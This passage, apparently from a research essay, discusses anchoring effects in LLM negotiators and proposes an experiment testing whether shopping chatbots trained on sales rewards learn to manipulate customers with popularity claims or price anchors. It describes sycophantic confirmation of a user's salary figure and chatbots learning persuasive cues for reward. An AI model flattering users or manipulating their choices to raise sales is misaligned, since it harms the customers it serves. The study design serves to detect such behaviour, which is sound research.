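The seller in that experiment was a language model, and such models are susceptible to anchors too. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), model buyers generally paid more for a camera when the seller first asked for $550 than when it asked for $520. The low offers may therefore have worked on the simulated seller because of a weakness in language models, and people may be harder or easier to anchor.

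Some models resist anchoring better than others. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 as buyers facing the same opening price, and o1 got a lower price in 35 of 50 selected cases. In one apartment negotiation, the seller opened at $2,850 and GPT-4o settled at $2,400, although its target was $1,530.

A chatbot that anchors on a user's number can harm the user without exploiting their biases. For example, a user might ask whether $60,000 is a reasonable salary to request for a job that usually pays $80,000. If the chatbot starts from the user's number and suggests $65,000, it makes the same mistake a person might. If it confirms $60,000 because users like to hear that they were right, it is being sycophantic. Neither answer shows that the chatbot has learned to anchor people, which would require it to introduce a number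 because of its effect on them.

### A direct test of either cue

Researchers could test social proof and anchoring by training three copies of one shopping chatbot on different rewards. The first copy would learn from ratings and the second from predicted sales, with no instruction to mention popularity or high prices. The third would also learn from predicted sales, but the cue being tested would no longer affect its reward. For social proof, a program would delete claims about other customers before the reward model scored an answer. For anchoring, the program would average the scores for each answer with the products listed in several orders. If claims of popularity became more common in the second copy but not in the third, the cause would be the higher sales scores those claims received.

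The reward model would need data from a shop that added such claims to randomly chosen answers. Otherwise it might learn only that popular products sell well, which could be because they are good. If a claim raised the share of customers who buy from 40% to 42%, the shop would need about 19,000 customers, half of whom saw the claim, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Checking the trained copies would take much less data. About 2,300 answers from each would usually be enough to detect a rise in such claims from 1% of answers to 2%.

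Finally, the researchers would randomly give each new customer answers from either the second or third copy, then record what they bought, what they returned and whether they would make the same choice again. Before asking whether they would choose the same product, the researchers could show them all the prices in a neutral order or explain how the popular product had become popular. They would also have to check whether the chatbot's claims about other customers were true.
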